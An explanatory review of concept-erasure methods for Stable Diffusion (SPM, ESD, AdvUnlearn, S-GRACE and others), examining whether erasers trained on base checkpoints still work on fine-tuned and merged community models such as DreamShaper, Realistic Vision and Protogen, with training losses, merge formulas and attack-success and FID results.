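# Using a concept eraser trained on base Stable Diffusion with fine-tuned and merged models

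## Base models, derived models and erasers

A concept eraser is a small change to the weights of an image generator that stops it from depicting one thing, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style or nudity. Most published erasers target Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers usually train an eraser on an official release, called a base checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights). Many people instead run a derived checkpoint, which a hobbyist or company made by training an official release further, blending it with other models, or both. Whether the eraser still works on a derived checkpoint depends on which weights it changes and how much those weights differ from the base checkpoint's.

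### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Stable Diffusion 1.x works in a compressed space. An autoencoder shrinks pictures to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and expands the finished latent back into a picture. The networks that matter for erasure operate between these two steps.

The text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The model card *stable diffusion v1 5* describes it as a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and "fixed" means that Stable Diffusion's developers did not change its weights while they trained the rest of the model.

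The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, forms the image. During training, developers add random noise to the latents of real pictures and teach the denoiser to predict that noise. In the notation of Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, the prediction is

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, c, t | θ)

where xₜ is the noisy latent at step t, c is the encoded prompt and θ stands for the denoiser's weights. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, asks the denoiser for a prediction, removes some of the predicted noise and repeats. Lyu and colleagues used 30 such steps per image.

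The prompt enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*). The queries Q come from the partly denoised image, the keys K and values V come from the text vectors, and d is the length of a key. Each part of the image draws on the words most relevant to it. The word "Snoopy" can therefore affect the picture only through the text encoder's vectors and the denoiser's response to them, and an eraser can change either one.

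### Training an eraser

An eraser is trained on the generator's own noise predictions. The trainer picks a target prompt, say "Snoopy", and a surrogate, which may be an empty prompt or a substitute such as "dog". Given the same noisy latent, the frozen original model predicts the noise for the surrogate, and the model with the eraser predicts the noise for the target. The optimiser adjusts the eraser to shrink the gap between the two predictions until "Snoopy" steers the denoiser roughly as the surrogate would. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an early method on which many later ones build, starts from the frozen model's prediction for the empty prompt, shifts it away from that model's prediction for the target, and trains the eraser to match the result.

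Lyu and colleagues use a more general loss, which accepts any surrogate:

L = E ‖ ε(xₜ, c_tar, t | θ, eraser) − [ε_sur − η(ε_tar − ε_sur)] ‖²

Here ε_tar and ε_sur are the frozen model's own predictions for target and surrogate, and E is an average over latents and time steps. When η is zero, the goal in the square brackets is the surrogate's prediction. A positive η moves the goal past the surrogate, away from the target. When Lyu and colleagues raised η from 0.5 to 10 for a Snoopy eraser, the match between the images and the word "Snoopy" fell from 57.49 to 50.59, but pictures of other characters changed slightly more. Most methods also add a second term that penalises any change in the predictions for prompts the eraser should not affect.

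Training the eraser requires no pictures of Snoopy. Every prediction in the loss comes from the base checkpoint, not from any derived model, so training fits the eraser to the base checkpoint's version of Snoopy.

ESD overwrites the generator's own weights. An adapter leaves them frozen and stores the change separately, so that a layer with weight matrix W computes with

W + γΔE

where ΔE is the learned change and γ is the strength, a multiplier that switches the eraser off at zero. SPM, the eraser that Lyu and colleagues built, is an adapter of this kind with rank one. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can push a layer's output. A change of rank r to an m × n matrix takes r(m + n) numbers to store, so for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 a rank-one change takes 2,000 numbers in place of a million. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter that hobbyists trade in large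 numbers, rests on the same economy, usually at a higher rank.

A rank-one eraser holds two vectors per layer, v_reg and v_sig, and an input x produces the output Wx + γ(v_reg · x)v_sig. The product v_reg · x measures how much of one pattern the input contains, and the output shifts along the fixed direction v_sig in proportion. When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey Mouse at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, the match between image and name fell from 71.94 for the untouched model to 63.04, 61.96, 62.70 and 62.01, respectively. The higher ranks showed no consistent improvement that would justify a larger eraser.

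Such a file loads onto any checkpoint whose layers have the same shapes. Loading successfully doesn't mean the eraser will suppress the concept, because the vector v_reg was trained to detect Snoopy from the base model's internal signals, and a derived model's signals may differ.

### Where derived checkpoints come from

Full fine-tuning continues training on new images and can change every weight in the denoiser. DreamBooth is a narrower form of it. The user supplies a few photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, with captions that include a rare word. After training, including this trigger word in a prompt makes the model generate that dog in any setting the prompt describes.

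A LoRA starts as a separate file, but a user can merge it permanently into the checkpoint. ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Model Merging Examples* treats LoRAs as a patch on the model's weights, and once someone saves the patched weights, the LoRA is no longer visible as a separate part.

Merging needs no training at all. The web interface of the developer AUTOMATIC1111, a popular program for running Stable Diffusion, offers two formulas:

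Weighted sum: A · (1 − M) + B · M

Add difference: A + (B − C) · M

A, B and C are whole checkpoints, and M is a number the user chooses. The two formulas differ in how much of each parent's training they keep. Suppose A and B both descend from a base W₀, so that A = W₀ + Δ_A and B = W₀ + Δ_B. The weighted sum equals W₀ + (1 − M)Δ_A + MΔ_B, which keeps all of the base but scales down each parent's changes. If C is the base, add difference gives W₀ + Δ_A + MΔ_B, which includes both parents' changes in full when M = 1. ComfyUI Wiki describes using add difference to turn a model into an inpainting model (one that fills in a masked part of a picture) by subtracting the base from an existing inpainting model and adding the result to the model being converted.

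A merged model's parents have to be of the same type. *Model Merging* (cmdr2, 2023) tells users to merge Stable Diffusion 1.4 models only with other 1.4 or 1.5 models. Merging can also change the text encoder, which the original developers had left fixed. *DreamShaper*, a reposted description of the community model of that name, asks people to use version 3.32 for mixing "so the clip error doesn't spread".

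### The checkpoints in published tests

Lyu and colleagues trained their erasers on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and loaded them onto v1.5 and onto Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper, three of the most downloaded community checkpoints. Other published tests use Protogen. The community checkpoints have quite different histories, and their labels are not always reliable.

Stable Diffusion v1.5 is an official release and, strictly speaking, a sibling of v1.4, because the developers trained both from v1.2. It is the easiest test of the group.

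Chilloutmix is a merge of a model called Basilmix and two "PoV Skin Texture" models, according to its maker's description. *Core ML Converted Model* reproduces that description, while emilianJR, who uploaded the copy that Lyu and colleagues used, gives only a link to the original. The maker recommends Chilloutmix for "nsfw" (sexually explicit) poses, which makes it a much harder case for a nudity eraser than v1.5.

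Lykon, the maker of DreamShaper 8, describes it in *Dreamshaper 8* as a fine-tune of v1.5. Lykon introduced the first version as "my mix model", so the line began as a merge, whatever training came later.

Realistic Vision's origins are less well documented. SG161222's *Realistic Vision V5.1 noVAE* gives recommended settings for the version that Lyu and colleagues tested but does not describe how it was made. Elsewhere, SG161222 has credited more than a dozen community models with making Realistic Vision possible, including two Protogen releases, HassanBlend and a merge of pornographic models. This strongly suggests that Realistic Vision was made by merging. In *HassanBlend1.5*, hassan describes HassanBlend as a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on thousands of images, with some minor merges added to soften it.

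Protogen shows how loosely people use the word "fine-tuned". darkstorm2150's *Protogen x3.4 (Photorealism) Official Release* describes the model as v1.5 fine-tuned on various image datasets, and says x3.4 continued the training of Protogen v2.2. But a table further down the page gives a merge recipe for x3.4, with 42.76% seek_art_mega, 24.44% modelshoot, 10.30% elldreth and smaller shares of other models. In v2.2, those three made up 52.50%, 30.00% and 12.64%. Each share in x3.4 is about 81% of its v2.2 value, which is what a weighted sum of v2.2 with roughly 19% of other material would produce.

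The recipe also includes 2.14% of an earlier HassanBlend. Realistic Vision credits both Protogen and HassanBlend, so it is probably related to Protogen. Testing an eraser on both Protogen and Realistic Vision therefore provides less evidence than two independent tests would.

### Transfer and persistence

People often confuse transfer and persistence, which differ in the order of events. In transfer, a user loads an eraser trained on the base model onto a derived model that is already finished. Persistence is whether the suppression survives when a model is fine-tuned after the concept has been erased from it.

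On paper, transfer and persistence both involve the same sum, base plus eraser plus fine-tune. In transfer, the fine-tune and the eraser are trained separately, each on weights that lack the other. In the persistence case, the fine-tuning starts from weights that already include the eraser's change, so it can counteract that change directly. Later experiments found that fine-tuning can bring concepts back even when nobody intends it. A good result on transfer is therefore little evidence of persistence. Likewise, if a model keeps its erasure through a round of fine-tuning, its eraser may still fail on somebody else's merge.

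### What the tests measure

The CLIP score rates how well an image matches a text by comparing CLIP's encodings of the two. For an erased concept, lower is better. Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 74.43 for Snoopy on Lyu and colleagues' scale. The score can also drop for reasons unrelated to the concept. Across variants of one Mickey eraser, it ranged from 45.68 to 63.04. Mickey was absent either way, so Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds and other parts of the picture.

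FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two sets of images using features extracted by an image-recognition network. Researchers use it mainly to measure side damage, comparing either a model's pictures before and after erasure, or generated pictures with real photographs across thousands of everyday captions. The comparison with photographs can miss severe damage to particular concepts. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with ESD, FID on everyday captions rose only from 13.24 to 13.68, while FID between the old and new pictures of Mickey Mouse reached 129.07.

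Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts that still produce the erased concept, according to an automatic classifier. The prompts are often adversarial, meaning that an attacker has optimised their wording to get around the eraser. Xie and colleagues define nearly the same quantity but call it "erasure success rate", which is confusing because lower is still better. A low ASR covers only the attacks tested, and it doesn't show that the model still works, since a model that produced only grey static would score zero.

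Most researchers measure nudity with NudeNet, which detects and labels body parts in an image. They generate images from a list of risky prompts, commonly the 4,703 in the I2P benchmark, and count the exposed body parts before and after erasure. This count excludes sexual images in which everyone is covered.

### Three views on protecting derived models

Lyu and colleagues argue that a well-made adapter for the denoiser, trained once on an official checkpoint, can work in all the models derived from it. Others would replace the text encoder instead, arguing that derived models largely share it. Xie and colleagues consider erasure in the text encoder lightweight and highly transferable, but more vulnerable to paraphrased and adversarial prompts. A third view is that model families, such as Stable Diffusion 1.x and the larger SDXL, differ so much that each needs its own eraser.

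## One eraser for every derived model

An eraser that works on every derived model saves training runs. Removing 20 characters from five checkpoints takes 100 erasers if each one works on only one checkpoint, and the number grows whenever a hobbyist uploads another merge. Lyu and colleagues designed SPM so that 20 erasers would be enough. A distributor trains each eraser once on Stable Diffusion v1.4, keeps the files in a library, and loads the ones needed for a given model. Lyu and colleagues call this a "one-size-fits-all" solution.

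On a derived model with weights W̃, a layer carrying several erasers computes

y = W̃x + Σ γ_c (v_reg,c · x) v_sig,c

with one term in the sum for each erased concept c. This is the earlier rank-one formula with the derived model's weights in place of the base model's. The vectors v_reg, which detects the concept, and v_sig, which cancels it, stay exactly as they were when training on v1.4 ended.

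### Holding other concepts still

Each SPM acts on the linear and convolution layers of the denoiser and adds about 0.05% to the model's parameters. Training begins with v_sig at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. The optimiser then reduces the erasing loss over 3,000 steps, usually with the intensity η at 1 and an empty prompt as the surrogate.

On its own, the erasing loss does a lot of collateral damage, because it doesn't penalise an eraser that also responds to Mickey Mouse or to dogs. Two earlier methods dealt with this by rehearsal, which means generating images from prepared prompts and retraining the model on them. Concept Ablation fine-tunes the generator to turn the target into a named substitute, and Selective Amnesia also penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's existing abilities. Lyu and colleagues object that a few thousand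 prompts cover very little of what the model can generate, and that retraining on them skews the rest.

Their alternative, Latent Anchoring, needs no images. The trainer samples vectors c from the text encoder's space with probability

P(c) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

where the cosine measures how closely c points in the same direction as the target's vector. With α at 1, the value Lyu and colleagues used, a vector with cosine 0.2 to "Snoopy" is eight times as likely to come up as one with cosine 0.9. For each sampled vector, a second loss compares the denoiser's prediction with and without the eraser:

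L_anc = E ‖ ε(xₜ, c, t | θ, eraser) − ε(xₜ, c, t | θ) ‖²

The full training loss is L_era + λL_anc, with λ set to 1,000 for characters. The sampling rule strongly preserves distant concepts and lets near-synonyms of the target change with it, as a distributor would want. In Lyu and colleagues' samples, "Mickey" and "Mickey Mouse" disappear together, while an ordinary mouse is largely preserved. The Mickey eraser also visibly alters Minnie Mouse, which they list among their failures, though they add that people may disagree about how far an erasure should spread.

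Like the erasing loss, L_anc uses only the weights of v1.4, so Latent Anchoring protects v1.4's rendering of Pikachu but not necessarily a derived model's.

### Setting the strength from the prompt

Several erasers on one model interfere with each other even after anchoring, because their corrections add up. Lyu and colleagues address this with Facilitated Transport, which sets each eraser's strength γ separately for every prompt. It computes two scores and uses the larger.

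One score, s_f, is the cosine similarity between the CLIP encodings of the concept's name and of the whole prompt. It works poorly on long prompts. For "Van Gogh" and the prompt "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh", the similarity is only 0.46, so the eraser would run at less than half strength on a prompt that names its target outright. The other score corrects for this by counting tokens, the word fragments into which the text encoder splits its input:

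s_t = (tokens of the concept's name that also occur in the prompt) / (tokens in the concept's name)

Every token of "Van Gogh" occurs in the prompt, so s_t is 1 and γ = max(0.46, 1) = 1. A prompt about Picasso shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", so γ equals the CLIP similarity.

This rule suits transfer well. The token count depends only on the prompt and the tokenizer, so a prompt that names Snoopy fully activates the Snoopy eraser in any derived model, however much its weights have changed. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested SPM on v1.4 with the rule and with γ fixed at 1. The Snoopy results were identical, as expected when every test prompt contains the name. The FID for Mickey Mouse was 31.21 with the rule and 43.03 without it.

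The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the prompt, not on the image. When the prompt includes "Mickey" but v1.4 draws something else, the eraser still switches on and disturbs an image that had no Mickey in it. The opposite error matters more to a distributor, because the eraser can miss a prompt that describes the target without naming it. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 erasing methods on v1.4 with prompts that named the target and prompts that only described it. They had a language model write the descriptions and tried to keep ones that made the unerased model draw the target. SPM's cat eraser scored 0.97 out of 1 when the prompt named the cat and 0.00 when it only described one, meaning that the checks found a cat in every image. With their SPM eraser for Van Gogh, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced an image in full Van Gogh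 style.

A low γ on such prompts could explain only part of the result, because ESD has no prompt-dependent strength and its Van Gogh eraser also went from 0.98 on named prompts to 0.00 on descriptions. Erasers trained on a name seem to generalise badly to paraphrases of it, and Facilitated Transport probably makes that somewhat worse.

### Results on the base model

Lyu and colleagues tested the Snoopy eraser on v1.4 with 80 prompt templates, such as "graffiti of the Snoopy", and generated ten images per template. They did the same for five concepts that the eraser should not affect. In the table, the Snoopy column shows the CLIP score, the next five columns show the FID between images generated before and after erasure, and the last column shows the FID against real photographs. Lower values are better in every column.

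| Method | Snoopy | Mickey | SpongeBob | Pikachu | Dog | Legislator | Everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | 74.43 | – | – | – | – | – | 13.24 |
| SPM | 55.48 | 28.39 | 30.75 | 18.61 | 10.11 | 7.40 | 13.24 |
| ESD | 44.50 | 129.07 | 113.90 | 72.18 | 45.94 | 55.18 | 13.68 |
| Concept Ablation | 59.81 | 110.85 | 79.49 | 71.22 | 96.36 | 55.74 | 15.42 |
| Selective Amnesia | 64.59 | 53.64 | 57.65 | 42.95 | 75.72 | 47.42 | 16.84 |

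ESD suppresses Snoopy most strongly but also badly damages other cartoon characters. When ESD erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Mickey fell from 71.94 to 54.01, which is lower than the score for Snoopy after SPM erased him. SPM left Mickey at 71.52. Li and colleagues reproduced the original side-damage figures to within three points using a different sampling program, getting 31.21 for Mickey, 31.96 for SpongeBob and 19.82 for Pikachu.

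SPM's suppression looks less secure. Lyu and colleagues also had CLIP label each "Snoopy" image as either the target or the surrogate. CLIP labeled 77.62% of ESD's images as the surrogate but only 20.12% of SPM's, so by this measure about four in five SPM images still looked more like Snoopy than the surrogate. Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient, based on sample pictures. Li and colleagues' results give some indirect support. On their CLIP scale, SPM lowered Snoopy's score from 28.51 to 23.72, almost level with the 23.50 of their own method, SPEED. When they showed SPEED's images to 30 people, 98.20% of the votes were that Snoopy was gone, so an image can get a middling CLIP score even when Snoopy is missing. Nobody put SPM's images to the same vote, though.

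SPM loses much less erasure strength on painters' styles. Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ for styles, and report a CLIP score (lower is better) of 51.80 for an erased Van Gogh, against 50.64 for ESD. For Picasso, SPM scored 49.22 and ESD 57.45. Erasing Van Gogh changed Picasso's style by an FID of 35.39 with SPM and 94.88 with ESD.

A library of erasers is only useful if people can load many of them together, and the evidence on whether they can is mixed. With Snoopy, Mickey and SpongeBob all erased, Pikachu's FID rose from 18.61 to 33.19, still far below ESD's 137.23. Lyu and colleagues also show images with 20 Disney characters erased in which other subjects remain intact. Li and colleagues tested celebrities, who resemble each other more than cartoon characters do. Erasing ten of them with SPM reduced a detector's accuracy on 100 other celebrities from 89.66% to 51.79%. With 50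 erased, pictures of the other celebrities turned into noise, while images for everyday captions still matched their text almost as well as before. We would expect this pattern from the formula for γ, because any celebrity's name is somewhat similar to all 50 erased names, so 50 partial corrections add up on one face, while a caption about a bus triggers hardly any of them.

### Loading the eraser onto derived models

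In the transfer study, Lyu and colleagues loaded their erasers onto v1.5 and the three community checkpoints without further training. In the images they published, the target is gone and the rest of the scene is largely unchanged.

The cat eraser faced the hardest test, because community models draw cats in costumes, as warriors and as half-human figures, and the eraser had learned only from the word "cat" on the official model. Lyu and colleagues show eight before-and-after pairs: four from Realistic Vision, one from DreamShaper and three from Chilloutmix. The cat disappears from the scene in some pairs and becomes a person in others, often one who still has cat ears.

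Lyu and colleagues attribute the people to the derived models, which their makers often tune to produce attractive human figures. When the eraser suppresses the cat, the model draws what it produces most readily. They suggest that the ears survive because the models associate "cat ears" with humans more than with cats, noting that both official Stable Diffusion and the community models draw people wearing cat ears when given that prompt. This account is plausible, and it matters to distributors because it implies that the derived model determines what replaces the erased target. The replacement hardly matters for a cat, but if the target is a copyrighted character, a human figure that keeps the character's most recognisable feature may not be much of an improvement.

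Lyu and colleagues also transferred erasers that replace one concept with another, such as one that turns Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader, and the substitution again carried over in the sample images. A nudity eraser carried over to Chilloutmix in most of the printed samples, though they acknowledge a failure at normal strength.

All of this evidence consists of sample images. Lyu and colleagues report no CLIP score, error rate or FID for any derived model, so we can't tell how often the eraser fails on Realistic Vision or how much it damages images of Pikachu there. The images show that transfer can happen on checkpoints with quite different histories, but not how often it does. Even if the eight cat prompts had been a random sample and all eight counted as successes, an eraser that failed 30% of the time would still produce that result about once in 17 tries (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The introduction's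 claim that SPMs can remove concepts from "all DM derivatives at once" (DM stands for diffusion model) goes far beyond the evidence from four checkpoints.

Running the Snoopy test on Realistic Vision, with and without the eraser, would have taken under an hour and a half on one GPU. The test used 800 images on v1.4, and Lyu and colleagues report about three seconds per image. *Growth Inhibitors for Suppressing Inappropriate Image Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2024), which describes another add-on eraser, does report nudity-removal, FID and CLIP scores after deployment on several Stable Diffusion models.

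The study also lacks a comparison with earlier fine-tuning methods. Lyu and colleagues state that these methods do not transfer, but they show no attempt to transfer one. A user could subtract v1.4 from an ESD-erased copy of v1.4 and add the difference to Realistic Vision, using the add-difference formula that hobbyists use for merging. If this worked about as well as SPM, transfer would be a general property of related checkpoints, and SPM's advantage would be its small files and smaller effect on neighbouring concepts.

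### What transfer saves

Lyu and colleagues calculate the GPU time needed to erase c concepts from n models and then generate p images with each model. Their example uses 20 concepts, five models and 60 prompts. The table gives the totals in GPU-hours on an NVIDIA A100. The five-model totals are theirs, and the one-model totals come from setting n = 1 in the same formulas.

| Method | Preparation and training | One model | Five models |
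|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 1.2c | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| ESD | 0.7cn | 14.05 | 70.25 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.4cn | 8.05 | 40.25 |
| Selective Amnesia | 20n + 40cn | 820.05 | 4,100.25 |

Training twenty SPM erasers takes 24 hours, whether they are used on one model or five hundred. The remaining half hour in the five-model total is image generation. The other methods have to be retrained for each model. SPM takes longer to train per concept than ESD or Concept Ablation, so it is the slowest of the three on a single model. It becomes faster overall than ESD at two models and Concept Ablation at four.

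The saving therefore depends entirely on transfer. If the distributor had to train a new set of erasers for each derived model, SPM's training time would rise to 1.2cn, or 120 hours in the example. That is about 50 hours more than ESD and three times as much as Concept Ablation. If the erasers worked on three of the five models, the distributor would need three sets (one for those three models and one for each of the other two), which would take 72 hours, slightly more than ESD. Without the success rates, which are missing, the distributor can't tell whether 24.5 hours is realistic.

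SPM also slows image generation for users, though this has little effect in the example because it assumes only 60 images per model. Each loaded eraser adds 0.15 seconds per image, so 20 erasers double the generation time from three seconds to six. After 19,200 images in total, the added time equals the 16 hours of training that SPM saves the distributor compared with Concept Ablation. After 55,200 images, it equals the 46 hours saved compared with ESD. Users of five popular checkpoints would quickly generate more images than that.

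Faster methods have also made saving GPU time a weak reason to want an eraser that transfers to derived models. Li and colleagues' SPEED uses a formula, with no training, to calculate the change to the cross-attention weights. It erased 10 celebrities from v1.4 in 3.8 seconds and 100 in five. The formula takes the model's own weights as an input, so each derived model needs its own run. Li and colleagues applied the method to DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, again showing only images. Erasing 20 concepts from five models would take well under a minute of computing, compared with 24 hours for SPM. An eraser that transfers still spares the distributor from obtaining every derived checkpoint, which matters when strangers publish new merges every day.

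## Replacing the text encoder instead

SPM changes the denoiser, the part that people usually retrain when they make a derived model. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) argue against this approach and say that a portable eraser belongs in the text encoder. They note that makers of community models often keep the text encoder fixed and that few different encoders are in use, so erasing a concept from one of them might be more useful than erasing it from a denoiser.

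This approach swaps a component and does not add an adapter. The distributor retrains the CLIP encoder from v1.4 or v1.5 until prompts for the concept stop working, then publishes the whole encoder. The user puts it in place of the encoder in their own checkpoint. For a prompt p, the derived model's noise prediction changes from

ε(xₜ, T̃(p), t | θ̃)

to

ε(xₜ, T_erased(p), t | θ̃)

where T̃ is the derived model's own encoder and θ̃ stands for its denoiser weights, which stay as its maker left them. An SPM file leaves every weight of the derived model in place, so the two approaches aren't directly comparable. But the encoder studies report attack success rates on community checkpoints, which Lyu and colleagues did not.

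### A ten-second eraser

Fuchi and Takagi's method trains the text encoder on four real pictures of the target, captioned with templates such as "a photo of a {Object Name}". Unlike ordinary training, it adjusts the encoder to make the frozen denoiser predict the added noise worse. Nothing in this objective limits the damage, so they stop after four or five passes through the pictures. Erasing Van Gogh's style took seven to eight seconds, compared with the 2.5 hours they list for SPM. Across ten object classes, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of images on average, down from 85%.

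The method strongly affects neighbouring concepts. Erasing Monet's style changed pictures in Van Gogh's style by an FID of 252, compared with 57 for SPM. Fuchi and Takagi object that FID treats the unerased model's pictures as the correct answer, but a change that large is hard to attribute to the metric.

To test transfer, they put an encoder with Snoopy erased into v1.4 and an encoder with the Eiffel Tower erased into DreamShaper. The tower is missing from the DreamShaper images they printed. They conclude that "we can be sure" a concept erased from an encoder is also gone from any model that uses the same encoder. The scores from later studies don't support that much confidence.

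### Training the encoder against attacks

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder on prompts designed to bring back the erased concept. Training runs for 1,000 iterations, each with an attack and a defence.

The attack puts a random vector in front of the target prompt and adjusts it over 30 steps, until the partly erased model predicts nearly the same noise as the original model does for the target. The vector need not correspond to any real word. The defence then applies the ESD loss to the attacked prompt and penalises changes on ordinary prompts:

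L = L_ESD(attacked prompt) + λ E ‖ ε_erased(xₜ, c, t) − ε_original(xₜ, c, t) ‖²

Here c is an ordinary prompt and λ, which is 0.3 for nudity, sets how strongly training protects such prompts. Zhang and colleagues drew five of them per iteration from a set of 243, all of the form "a photo of [object]". They had first used a language model to remove any that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose from 21.13% to 38.03%, presumably because the second term was protecting some of what the first was meant to remove.

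They tested with a separate attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, which puts five tokens in front of each prompt and optimises them against the model being tested. The table shows the results for nudity on v1.4, with FID measured against real photographs.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
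| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

SPM did much worse on this test, with an attack success rate of 91.55%. Applying plain ESD to the text encoder blocked nearly every attack but ruined the generator's ordinary pictures. AdvUnlearn blocked somewhat fewer attacks but kept FID close to normal. It was less resistant to CCE, an attack that learns a new word vector from pictures of the concept, which succeeded 39.44% of the time.

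AdvUnlearn is also slow. At 78.57 seconds per iteration, one encoder takes about 22 hours on a single GPU. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, cut this to four minutes with a method called S-GRACE. Its attack stage still uses the denoiser, but its erasing stage works only on the encoder's output. For an attack prompt a, the erasing loss is

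[1 + cos(T₀(target), T(a))] + 1.2 [1 − cos(T₀(a), T(a))]

where T₀ is the original encoder and T the one in training. The first bracket pushes the attack prompt's new encoding away from the target's original one. The second keeps it near the attack prompt's own original encoding, so that it lands on something related to the target. A third term holds the encodings of 16 anchor prompts still. Without the second bracket or the third term, no attack succeeded, but FID rose to around 90 because the model could no longer draw coherent pictures. With all three, the attack success rate on v1.4 was 12.68%.

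### Scores on community models

Each team trained a text encoder on v1.4 to remove nudity, then put that encoder into v1.5, DreamShaper and Protogen v2.2 without further training. The table shows attack success rates under UnlearnDiffAtk, with the relative reduction from each model's starting value in brackets.

| Model | Own encoder | AdvUnlearn encoder | S-GRACE encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 (used for training) | 100% | 21.13% (79%) | 12.68% (87%) |
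| SD v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% (83%) | 22.70% (76%) |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% (32%) | 43.97% (51%) |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% (48%) | 23.24% (72%) |

AdvUnlearn works as well on v1.5 as on v1.4, the model it came from, which is the least we should expect from such closely related releases. On DreamShaper, it loses more than half of its effect, and about three in five attacks still succeed. The altered denoisers can evidently generate nudity from text vectors that no longer produce it in v1.4.

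S-GRACE does better than AdvUnlearn on both community models, by 17 points on DreamShaper and 20 on Protogen. With about 142 prompts per model, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference on v1.5 could be. One possible reason for the gaps is that AdvUnlearn adjusts the encoder until v1.4's denoiser stops responding to the concept, which may fit the encoder to that particular denoiser. S-GRACE's erasing stage changes the text vectors directly, regardless of which denoiser uses them. Neither team tested this explanation.

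Both experiments lack a useful control. "Own encoder" means the encoder that came with each checkpoint, so the swap both removes any changes the maker had made to the encoder and adds the erasure. If those changes had made nudity more likely in DreamShaper, an unmodified v1.4 encoder would also have lowered the score. Running the attack on DreamShaper with that unmodified encoder would have separated the two effects.

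The scores also measure how often the eraser fails when users are trying to defeat it. When Yin and colleagues ran the same risky prompts on v1.4 without an attack, AdvUnlearn let through 7.75% and S-GRACE 2.11%. Failure rates on DreamShaper and Protogen are probably lower in ordinary use too, but neither team reports those rates.

These transfer tests cover only nudity, which may be unusually hard to erase. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining the encoder's first layer was enough to erase objects and styles, while nudity needed more layers. On v1.4, only 2% of attacks on their encoders succeeded for Van Gogh's style and 6% for churches. A character eraser might therefore transfer better than the nudity scores suggest. Violence and illegal activity are harder to erase than nudity. On v1.4, 37.62% of attacks on S-GRACE succeeded for violence and 73.47% for illegal activity, which leaves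 much less protection to transfer.

### The cost in image quality

Both teams measured ordinary image quality after the swap. The CLIP scores in the next table are for everyday captions, so higher is better. AdvUnlearn's CLIP scores are multiplied by 100 to match S-GRACE's scale. AdvUnlearn's figures come from 10,000 captions and S-GRACE's from a set of 30,000, so their FID values are not comparable.

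| Model | AdvUnlearn FID | AdvUnlearn CLIP | S-GRACE FID | S-GRACE CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 16.70 → 19.34 | 31.1 → 29.0 | 14.05 → 15.01 | 31.34 → 29.44 |
| SD v1.5 | 16.86 → 19.27 | 31.1 → 28.9 | 13.90 → 12.27 | 31.39 → 30.75 |
| DreamShaper | 23.01 → 27.40 | 31.2 → 29.5 | 21.50 → 20.06 | 31.75 → 30.79 |
| Protogen | 20.63 → 24.47 | 31.4 → 29.8 | 18.55 → 16.39 | 31.87 → 31.15 |

AdvUnlearn raises FID by 2.41 on v1.5, 3.84 on Protogen and 4.39 on DreamShaper. By this measure, it does the most damage to Protogen and DreamShaper, the models it protects least, although their CLIP scores fall slightly less than v1.5's.

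With S-GRACE, FID improves on all three models that receive the encoder. This is weak evidence that the swap made them better, because a stylised community model's images can move closer to real photographs if the model loses some of its style. Fuchi and Takagi saw FID improve from 13.90 to 13.49 after erasing the Eiffel Tower, and took this as a sign that the metric is unsuitable.

S-GRACE's results also differ surprisingly between v1.4 and v1.5, given how similar the two models are. AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP scores are nearly identical on both. Moving S-GRACE from v1.4 to v1.5 raises the attack success rate from 12.68% to 22.70% but also improves FID and CLIP. In Yin and colleagues' experiments on v1.4, a setting that erased less changed all three scores in the same directions. They may have transferred an encoder with weaker erasure than the one they scored on v1.4. If so, S-GRACE's best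 protection score and its small quality losses on other models come from two different encoders.

### A LoRA-tuned denoiser and Flux

Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, tried encoder swaps on two other kinds of model. Their method, HiRM, retrains only the first of the encoder's layers (strictly, its first transformer block), where earlier research had located visual attributes such as style. It computes the loss on the final layer's output, where the meaning of the whole prompt comes together. In the version they used for most transfer tests, the loss pulls the output for the target towards a random direction:

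L = (1/T) Σ ‖ h_t − c · r_t ‖²

where h_t is the final vector for token t, r_t is a random vector of length one, c sets how far to push, and T is the number of tokens.

The first test used a Stable Diffusion denoiser fine-tuned with a LoRA to make prettier pictures. In the published images, the HiRM encoder removes a dog but keeps the park in the background, and prompts for cats and lakes still work. Diff-QuickFix, an earlier method that edits one matrix in the encoder's first layer, also transferred well.

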